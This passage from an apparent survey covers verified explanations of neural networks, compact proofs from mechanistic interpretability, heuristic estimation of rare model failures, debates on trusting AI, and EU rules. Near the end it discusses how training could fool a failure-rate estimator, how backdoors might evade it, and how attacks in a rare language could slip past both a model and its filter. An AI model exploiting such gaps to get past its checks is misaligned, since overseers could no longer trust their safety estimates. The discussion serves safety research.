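The explanation depends, however, on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. With ε = 0.35, suppose it tries feature 1 of the linear classifier first. This feature can lower the total by only 1.05, so the algorithm frees it. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the drop to 1.4, and freeing feature 3 instead would raise it to 1.75, so both go into the explanation, {2, 3}. If the algorithm starts with features 2 and 3, it frees both and keeps only feature 1. Both explanations are correct and minimal, but the first is twice as long.

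The algorithm works with any verifier, so it benefits from every improvement in verification. It also inherits the verifier's limits. If a query times out, the algorithm has to keep the feature, so the explanation is still correct but may contain unnecessary features.

### VeriX

In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied this algorithm to image networks. Their tool, VeriX, deletes or inverts each pixel in turn to measure how much the network's confidence changes, then frees the least influential pixels first. Earlier work on formal explanations had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that distinguished two digits. VeriX's main digit network was still tiny, with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs each and 92% accuracy. Its traffic-sign network had two small convolutional layers and recognised ten kinds of sign with 94% accuracy.

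The table lists average explanation sizes and times per image. The perturbation budget was 5% of the pixel range for digits and 0.5% for signs. LIME and Anchors are informal methods, and Anchors searches for image segments that should almost guarantee the label.

| Method | Digits, pixels out of 784 | Time | Signs, pixels out of 1,024 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
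| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |

Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations from Anchors by combining them with other images from the same collection. Across 1,000 such changes per explanation, the label stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs. They list VeriX at 100% beside these figures, but that number comes from proofs that cover changes of 5% or 0.5%. Putting another picture in the background is a much bigger change, and VeriX's explanations might fail that test too. The experiment is good evidence against the near-guarantee Anchors offers, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

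VeriX's explanations contain information people would probably have missed. For digits, they include many black background pixels as well as the white strokes. When VeriX keeps a pixel because the prediction can change, it also returns a counterexample, and these counterexamples show why the background matters. For one handwritten "1", changing some of the pixels in the explanation, along with the free ones, turned the prediction into "8", and changing others turned it into "5" or "2". Certain places had to be black for the network not to predict those digits.

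### Larger networks

Querying the verifier for every pixel becomes slow as networks grow. On a somewhat larger convolutional network for traffic signs, VeriX took 3.6 hours per image with a budget of 3%. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe its successor, VeriX+, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. VeriX+ tries to free half of the pixels with one query and splits them into smaller groups only if that fails. The researchers report that it takes up to 90% less time on digits and that a better pixel order makes explanations up to 38% smaller on signs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by computing the explanation on a smaller, simplified network and then refining it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) proposes a different type of explanation that takes only one query.

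Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, mostly avoid choosing an order. They enclose the network between straight lines, as many verifiers do, and use these bounds to calculate the most each pixel could contribute to changing the label. Any group of pixels whose contributions add up to less than the margin can be freed at once. In the linear classifier with ε = 0.35, the contributions are 1.05, 0.35 and 0.7. Starting with the smallest contribution, the method frees features 2 and 3 together and finds the shorter explanation, {1}.

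On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for VeriX+. FAME was faster on all four networks compared, but its explanations were slightly larger on one. FAME's explanations are minimal only with respect to its approximate bounds, so an exact verifier might be able to shorten them.

Boumazouza and colleagues then tried a small residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, with a budget of 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The reported average for the complete procedure is only 241, which is odd because the last stage can only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different images. They imply that the explanation contains between about half and three quarters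 of the picture.

The largest network explained this way in 2025 or 2026 seems to be one in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025). It has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights, and its designers trained it to be easy to verify. On three images of digits, with a budget of 0.25, the standard kind of explanation averaged 452 of 784 pixels and took about four hours. On three CIFAR-10 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, it averaged 731 of 1,024 pixels and took about seven hours.

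The verifier found no counterexample for any of the pixels in these explanations. The algorithm kept each one because a query timed out, so nobody knows how many were needed. De Palma and colleagues themselves consider such an explanation too large to be meaningful.

To fix this, they separate the pixels for which the verifier finds a counterexample from those it can't decide. They also let the undecided pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same three digits, the method took 74 minutes and found 207 pixels with counterexamples, leaving 249 undecided. In a published example, the pixels with counterexamples suggest a recognisable change from one digit to another. But the proof still requires the undecided pixels to stay fixed, so the pixels with counterexamples aren't a sufficient set by themselves.

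### What a true explanation leaves out

Researchers in formal explainability object that most other methods give no guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva cite evidence that well-known informal methods can produce incorrect explanations, and Wu and colleagues describe how this could do harm. Suppose an explanation attributes a skin diagnosis only to the patient's lesions, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses. The explanation is then false and may hide a bias. A proof that the lesion features form a sufficient set would rule out this error for one patient and one budget. The objection is strong, given how badly saliency maps did when researchers tested them.

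An obvious objection is that a list of pixels doesn't amount to understanding. One problem is length, since nobody can make much sense of 452 separate pixels. But even a short list can leave out what the network computes. Suppose a second function agrees with x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) everywhere except at (0, 0, 0), where it outputs 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), both functions have the same sufficient and contrastive sets, so someone who knew all of those sets couldn't tell which function had produced them.

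A tool usually reports only one sufficient set, though there may be a huge number of them. Suppose a function outputs 1 if at least 10 of its 20 inputs are 1, and all 20 happen to be 1. Any 10 inputs then form a sufficient set, so there are 184,756 correct explanations. The one an engineer sees depends on the order in which the algorithm tried the inputs. The other 10 inputs also matter to the function, even though the explanation omits them.

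The guarantee also covers only one input. A sufficient set predicts how the network will classify infinitely many altered versions of one picture, but it predicts nothing about other pictures, whereas the explanation of the PDF attack predicted how to disguise a new malicious file. People can look for a pattern across many explanations, as Wu and colleagues did when they concluded that digit networks check for the absence of white pixels. That conclusion is probably right, but it is a generalisation from examples and no verifier has proved it.

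Those who compute formal explanations can fairly answer that a true but partial explanation is better than a convincing false one. An explanation's size may also be useful to someone who never reads it. Wu and colleagues (2024) report that size helps to detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data. The complaint about pixels is also weaker when a network has few inputs and each one means something. De Palma and colleagues illustrate their method on a small nine-input classifier trained on a breast cancer database. The standard explanation for one case contains three of the nine features, two of them only because the verifier ran out of time. A doctor could look up what those three measurements are, but the explanation does not show how the network combines them.

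## Using an understanding of the network to prove or estimate its performance

Someone who knew how a network combines its features could reason about all possible inputs at once, and could probably write much shorter proofs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to get this knowledge by reverse engineering a network's weights and activations into steps a person can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of knowledge to write proofs, and measured how much computation they saved and how much precision they lost.

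These proofs cover average accuracy over all possible inputs, while the certificates described earlier cover robustness around one input. Even if a proof shows that a network gets at least 95% of its inputs right, an attacker may still be able to choose an input from the other 5%.

Some of the work on average accuracy also applies to robustness. If the inputs are randomly changed copies of one picture, average accuracy is the probabilistic robustness that PRBench measures. If there are only N equally likely inputs, a proof that accuracy is above 1 − 1/N rules out every failure. Work on average accuracy and work on robustness also share the problem of what to assume about the parts of a network that nobody has explained.

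### A network that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A transformer uses attention, a step that weights each item in a sequence and adds up information from the items in proportion to their weights. These networks had a single attention step and almost nothing else. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

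The researchers reverse engineered one network and then checked that the others worked the same way. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number that is smaller by one. The network then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Given 21, 20, 10 and 5, it puts about 77% of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20. Given 21, 20, 20 and 20, it still puts about 53% on 21.

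The order of the numbers hardly matters. Deleting the part of the attention step that depends on position left average accuracy at about 99.9%. Copying works less well for numbers below about 7, but that affects the answer only if all four numbers are that small, which happens about once in 7,000 sequences.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that holds for any weights and a computation on the weights of a particular network. The argument is short, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting the operations in the computation.

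The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy without using any understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, for example, the proof keeps the maximum, 50, fixed. It also keeps the 20 fixed, because the network gives its answer at the last position. The effect of having both a 10 and a 30 in the other places lies between the effect of two 10s and the effect of two 30s. If the network answers 50 for 10, 10, 50, 20, for 30, 30, 50, 20, and for a few other simple sequences, it must also answer 50 for the original. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which leaves roughly 64³ cases. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking everything, and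 proves that the network's accuracy is at least 95.31%.

A sub-cubic proof also uses what the researchers learned about attention, which is that numbers well below the maximum get so little weight that it hardly matters which ones they are. The proof treats all of them together and assumes the network copies whichever would do the most harm. It takes about 2²¹ operations, but the proven accuracy falls to 70.2%.

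Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variations on the sub-cubic proof. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the number of operations rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ |
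| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ |

The direct path carries the last number to the output without going through attention, and it has little effect on the answer. The last two proofs save hardly any operations. On larger networks, the total number of operations in these proofs would also grow about as fast as in the ordinary sub-cubic proof, because the researchers found no way to handle the copying step with fewer operations.

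The savings are larger for longer sequences. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far too many to run. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average lower bound on accuracy of 88.4%. This bound is loose, since the networks' true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%, but it is guaranteed over the full set of inputs.

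### Assuming the worst about the rest

A proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts of the network do, so it has to cover the case where they do the most harm. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, in which they replace the parts it leaves out with zeros or averages and see whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal ablation" because they replace those parts with the worst possible values.

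Taking the worst case of each part of a calculation separately can make a bound much too low. Suppose the correct answer's lead over its rival is the sum of two parts, both of which depend on the same number y. If y is 0, the parts contribute 0 and 5, and if y is 1, they contribute 5 and 0. The lead is always 5, but adding the minimum of each part gives a bound of 0. Interval bounds can be loose for the same reason, because they allow two ReLUs to be at their maximum together even when no input makes that happen.

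Understanding the network can fix this. Suppose the second part also depends on another number, which changes its value by at most 0.1 in either direction. Someone who knows this can move the second part's average for each y into the first part and take the worst case of only the remainder, which gives a bound of 4.9. Gross and colleagues used this trick in their sub-cubic proof, where it raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

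Small errors are harder to deal with when they pass through several steps. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the component that represents a number's size is about 620 times larger than the next largest, so "attention depends on size" is a very accurate description. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation. When the researchers instead simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the leftover errors adding up in the worst way at every multiplication.

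Suppose each multiplication adds up 32 leftover terms of size 0.1. If their signs are random, the total is typically √32 × 0.1 ≈ 0.57. If the signs all agree, the total is 3.2, about 5.7 times as large. Over three multiplications, the worst case grows to about 180 times the typical one. In the real networks, the proven limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

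Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will probably be much worse in deep networks, where errors pass through many more layers.

### Grading an explanation by its proof

These proofs can also be used to test whether an explanation is faithful. A proof built on a wrong description of attention is still valid, but its bound will be poor. Gross and colleagues found that proofs which simplified attention to a preference for size gave better bounds for the networks where that description was more accurate. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the description's accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

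*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging work in mechanistic interpretability, recommends compact proofs for grading explanations that researchers obtained by other methods. The researcher writes a verifier that takes the network and the explanation and returns a bound on the network's performance. A tight bound is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a verifier that needs little compute is evidence that the explanation is simple. The framework credits the method to Gross and colleagues and to two later papers, from 2024 and 2025.

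A weak bound is harder to interpret. The explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but leave out why small errors cancel. An engineer who wants to repair the network would need to know which it is, though Gross and colleagues would fairly say that both are gaps in understanding. They acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. In this study, most of the understanding came before the proofs, which measured it.

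### Assuming no structure instead

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded this work on compact proofs, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

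Proving that something has no hidden structure is often extremely hard. Most mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, because nobody has found a pattern that would make zeros more or less common, but nobody has proved it. Similarly, cryptographic hash functions are programs that scramble their input so thoroughly that the output looks random, but for some of them nobody has proved that the output has no hidden pattern.

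The Center's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives the best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. The estimate changes if somebody later finds more structure. For the 32 leftover terms above, a proof would have to allow for a total of 3.2, but a heuristic explanation would use the typical total of 0.57 until someone showed that the signs tend to agree.

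People who study networks already reason this way. If they find that one unit detects curves and passes its signal to a later unit, they usually assume that no third unit cancels the signal, unless they have seen one that does. The Center's researchers applied this reasoning to the networks that pick the largest number. They followed roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of bounding them, and their estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the bound from any of the compact proofs.

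### Counting surprise

A heuristic explanation has no proof length or guaranteed bound to judge it by, so the Center proposes surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. For example, a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have 10 bits. The total surprise of an explanation is the surprise of the patterns it describes plus the surprise that remains once those patterns are known, and a good explanation has a small total.

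The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE. Each contributes 1 bit, for a total of 256.

A simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Two random inputs make an OR gate output TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE is less surprising. Pointing out that the gate is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit, and the total becomes

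1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 107.25 bits

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. There are 15 pairs of matching places in the two halves. In the leftmost layer, there is always a NOT gate in one half but not in the other. In later layers, either both halves have one or neither does. Pointing this out costs 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125 by the time their signals reach the final gate. The OR gate is then a little more likely to output TRUE, with a probability of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The new total is

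16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 107.17 bits

In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it makes the bottom half always output the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final output is too. No surprise is left, and the total is 16 + 7 = 23 bits.

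Of the last three explanations, only the final one is a proof. The pattern of NOT gates shows a weakness in using the method to guide research. The full explanation depends on this pattern, but the pattern by itself lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so someone who kept only explanations that clearly reduced surprise might have discarded it.

Surprise accounting can also help us judge when to stop looking for a better explanation. The designer of this circuit chose the top half at random and derived the bottom half from it, so there is no more structure to find. For a trained network, the Center proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into training. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

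### Outputs too rare to sample

The Center's main use for such estimates is to find the probability of failures too rare to show up in any practical test. As calculated earlier, 300 attempts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, and a widely used system may need a rate many orders of magnitude lower.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the networks eight kinds of random text, such as Python code and Spanish words, and estimated how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the network's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples per case, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the network only about 65,536 times. That many random samples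 have less than a 1% chance of including an event with a probability of one in ten million.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the output occurs exactly when the text contains a certain phrase, which is present in one text in a million. If the evaluator puts the phrase in half of the texts, each of those texts gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths. Half of the texts produce the output, so the weighted average is one in a million, the correct probability.

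Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. It records the activations just before the output for 65,536 random inputs and splits each input's activations into two parts. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, giving over four billion combinations. Suppose the rare output needs both parts to be unusually high, and each is that high for one input in 10,000. The sample would contain about six or seven inputs where each part is that high, but almost certainly none where both are. If the parts are independent, recombining them gives roughly the right probability, one in 100 million.

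The table shows each method's average error, which is zero for a perfect estimate. Underestimates have a larger error than overestimates by the same factor, so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
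| Bell curve fitted to the output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling by a random walk through texts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. The decomposition beat the constant guess, but by less on the larger networks. With many more samples, the decomposition's error fell for a while and then levelled off above that of importance sampling, so the assumption of independence must have caused part of the error.

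Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like the decomposition because importance sampling has to find inputs that fail, which can be impossible. If a network computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produces a particular output, but they could easily estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a network to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training. Training it to lower an estimate based on activations would be new, and might remove failures that no attack had found.

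The ranking of the methods may depend on how Wu and Hilton scored them. Their score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They repeated the tests without the adjustment, using a score that allows zeros. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. The decomposition usually overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

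Parulekar and Liu also tried their own method, which breaks a rare event into more common ones. An event with a probability of one in 100 million can be reached in eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Their method takes these steps in the network's activations and doesn't need any text on which the network fails. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer networks and equally well on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate.

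Someone checking for catastrophic failures would probably prefer a method that overestimates the risk to one that underestimates it, but neither method is guaranteed to err in that direction. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's worst underestimates to its assumptions about how extreme activations can be. One would expect such errors from an estimate that assumes no further structure.

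### Competing with sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center gave its research a more specific goal. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. The Center's researchers conjecture that, given a record of how a network's weights came about, some method that reasons from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. They call this the matching sampling principle.

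The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The task was to estimate the average output of an MLP, a network of fully connected layers, when its inputs follow a bell curve. The MLPs had random weights and were not trained.

For example, we can calculate the average output of a single ReLU without sampling. If its input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 samples. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve, and the calculation can continue layer by layer. Wu and colleagues also track correlations between units and departures from the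 bell curve, because otherwise the errors would be too large.

For networks with 256 units per layer, Wu and colleagues' best methods were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current programs spend most of their running time on other steps, but Wu and colleagues expect that better programming could fix this.

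The advantage was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues compared their method with sampling using a similar amount of computation, enough for about 5,700 samples. For probabilities below one in 5,700, sampling does worse than guessing zero. Their method had an error of less than 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and remained the best of the methods they tried down to nearly 10,000 times lower.

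The result is striking, but networks with random weights are the easiest case for a method that assumes no structure, because they have hardly any. Training adds structure. When Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their methods are reliable only on untrained networks.

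The Alignment Research Center's recent *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, meant as a challenge to understand networks completely. Even these tiny networks are hard to understand, which shows how much work remains. The Center has also started a public contest to improve its estimates, but for networks with random weights rather than trained ones.

### An attacker who looks for missed structure

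A heuristic estimate can be wrong because it misses some structure, and an attacker has good reason to look for that structure. Suppose a system fails exactly when 20 conditions all hold, and each holds for half of all inputs. If nobody has found a connection between the conditions, the estimated failure rate is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. But if all 20 depend on the same feature of the input and always hold together, the system fails half the time, and an attacker who discovers this can make it fail every time. A proof would have to allow for this possibility, so its bound on the failure rate would be much higher than the estimate.

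Training against the estimate could create such cases, because the optimiser may lower the estimated failure rate by connecting the conditions in a way that the estimate doesn't detect, instead of removing failures.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an "adversarially robust estimator" of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The explanation behind the estimate would develop alongside the network during training, so any structure that training puts into the network, including a deliberate backdoor, should also appear in the explanation. Wu and colleagues agree that estimates for trained or maliciously designed networks will probably need a record of how the weights were trained or chosen, and they list both cases as open problems.

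An attacker may also choose a bad input without changing the network. To address this, Wu and Hilton propose estimating the failure rate over a very broad distribution of inputs, which gives at least a tiny probability to anything the system might receive. In principle, a low enough average failure rate would rule out even a single bad input. However, the required rate is extremely low. If an attack needs one exact sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random text has about a one in 10⁹⁴ chance of matching it. The published tests on language models go down to one in 10⁹.

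The best argument for heuristic estimates is that the alternatives are no more conclusive for large networks. Nobody can prove much about a network with billions of weights, and a better attack can always lower a measured robust accuracy. An estimate based on the network's workings could at least point to failures that no attack has found, which is a good reason to continue the research. But attacks already work on the networks people use, while the most impressive estimates are for untrained networks. Even if the research succeeds, it may be of little use to an outside evaluator who receives a finished network without a record of its training.

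## How evaluators choose when judging trustworthiness

An outside evaluator usually gets a finished system, some test results and perhaps a few explanations, and has to judge whether people should rely on the system. Philosophers disagree about which of these can justify trust. Reliabilists hold that a good enough track record can, even if nobody understands how the system works. Their critics reply that a track record is little evidence of how a system will perform once conditions change or someone attacks it.

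### Trusting a record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor may believe the output of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four indicators show whether a program is reliable: checks against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether the results depend on simplifications in the model, the history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. None of these requires anyone to follow the program's calculations, and doctors already use MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

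A strong argument against relying on explanations is that they can be as hard to check as the model they explain. Suppose a second program explains a classifier's diagnosis with a heatmap, and the doctor believes that the heatmap shows how the classifier works. If the second program is as hard to inspect as the classifier, the doctor would need another explanation to trust the heatmap. Some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, which is good evidence for this worry.

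The history of medicine also supports the reliabilists. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Some convincing theories did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two classifiers because nobody can explain it may miss more diagnoses, and the explanation of the one it chose may turn out to be false.

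### Right answers for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues against relying on the track record alone. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a network to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, taking the positive images from one public collection and the negative ones from another. The collections also differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders, and the network learns those differences. It does very well in testing because the test images come from the same two collections, but even when it is right about a patient, it may be right only by luck.

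Vandenburgh thinks users should trust an output only if they are in a position to know it is correct, which requires that it could not easily have been wrong. A high success rate doesn't guarantee this. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time, though its answer doesn't depend on the patient.

Another of Vandenburgh's examples shows the harm this can do. Suppose a network detects every Covid patient and never mislabels a healthy person, but also labels every SARS patient "Covid". In a hospital with 99 Covid patients for each SARS patient, 99% of its Covid diagnoses are right, but in a hospital with equal numbers, only 50% are. Someone who knew that the network mislabels SARS patients could have predicted the second figure by counting them, but no one could have predicted it from the first hospital's record alone.

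A reliabilist can answer that the second hospital should run its own tests. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability is local, and cite Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments and was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Local testing works well when conditions change slowly and someone is monitoring them, but it works poorly against an attacker, who changes the conditions on purpose after the test.

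For Vandenburgh, whether a trustworthy network must withstand attacks depends on how likely they are where it operates. People can recognise zebras at an ordinary zoo even though they can't tell a zebra from a mule painted with stripes. A hospital might protect its X-rays better by restricting who can alter them. A program that detects fake accounts on social media can't be protected this way, because its opponents supply the inputs. So an evaluator should first find out who controls the inputs. Judging how likely an attack is can be harder, since KataGo's players had years of apparently honest games before anyone used the ring.

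### One serious error

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects to reliabilism on different grounds. Suppose a face-recognition program for criminal investigations is almost always right and then identifies an innocent person as the culprit. Its success rate barely changes, but Humphreys thinks one such error can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) takes this objection seriously. Durán traces serious errors to a reliability indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and looks for conditions under which people should suspend or revise their trust.

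Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into a flight in 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number above 32,767, the largest value that the 16 bits reserved for it could hold. Durán says formal verification would have detected the fault.

The case is awkward for anyone who relies on a record alone, because the good record belonged to a different rocket. It also shows that Durán's defence depends on explanations, at least after a failure, since investigators had to find the cause before anyone could say which check had been missing.

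The two sides overlap. Durán and Jongsma propose adding transparency to the four indicators, calling it necessary but not sufficient, and an explanation can have a track record too. The description of KataGo's ring earned trust because people used it to win games against other programs. An evaluator who has checked an explanation's predictions on new inputs doesn't need a further explanation of the tool that produced it, which avoids the regress about heatmaps.

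### What laws and standards ask for

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. For robustness, the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and gives backup systems as one way to achieve this, but it sets no threshold and doesn't require a figure in the instructions.

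The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use them. A provider could hardly resolve an attack without some idea of its cause, but the article requires neither a written account of causes nor a proof.

This division doesn't match researchers' usage, which usually counts resistance to adversarial examples as robustness. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with the research. The same article requires the Commission to encourage measurement methods, but until those exist, a provider can choose a weak attack and report the result in good faith. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from the research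 institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions as suitable evidence, but it isn't law.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to a lack of standards, guidance and bodies to assess the systems. Some sectors, such as civil aviation, follow their own legislation for most purposes, and the European Union expects that legislation to eventually include requirements corresponding to Article 15.

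The standard on robustness is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's list of projects, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on it, and DIN gives the same date for a companion standard on accuracy. DIN lists an older part of the series under the title "Accuracy and robustness", which can mislead people searching for the robustness standard, because the summary of that part describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the same part under the name "transparency". Work on security is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft of cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, went to national standards bodies for comment in May.

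ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the international standard most directly concerned with proof. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, it covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. It helps someone who has decided to seek a proof, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to produce one. Another part of the series covers statistical methods.

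Two other documents fill gaps in Article 15. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. It is useful for writing a threat model but sets no pass mark. European aviation guidance on machine learning gives explanation a larger role. Under this guidance, developers should show that a trained model is stable and robust under the conditions it was designed for, and explanations for the people who build and use the system are a separate requirement.

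### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Where rules set no threshold, a developer can present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts from a main claim, such as "this assistant will not help a user build a weapon", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The developer also lists the argument's assumptions.

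Suppose a language model gives a forbidden answer on one attack attempt in 100, and a separate filter misses one forbidden answer in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both, and someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding. But the failures may have the same cause. If every request in some rare language gets past both the model and the filter, and the successful attacks all use that language, one attempt in 100 gets past both, and at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

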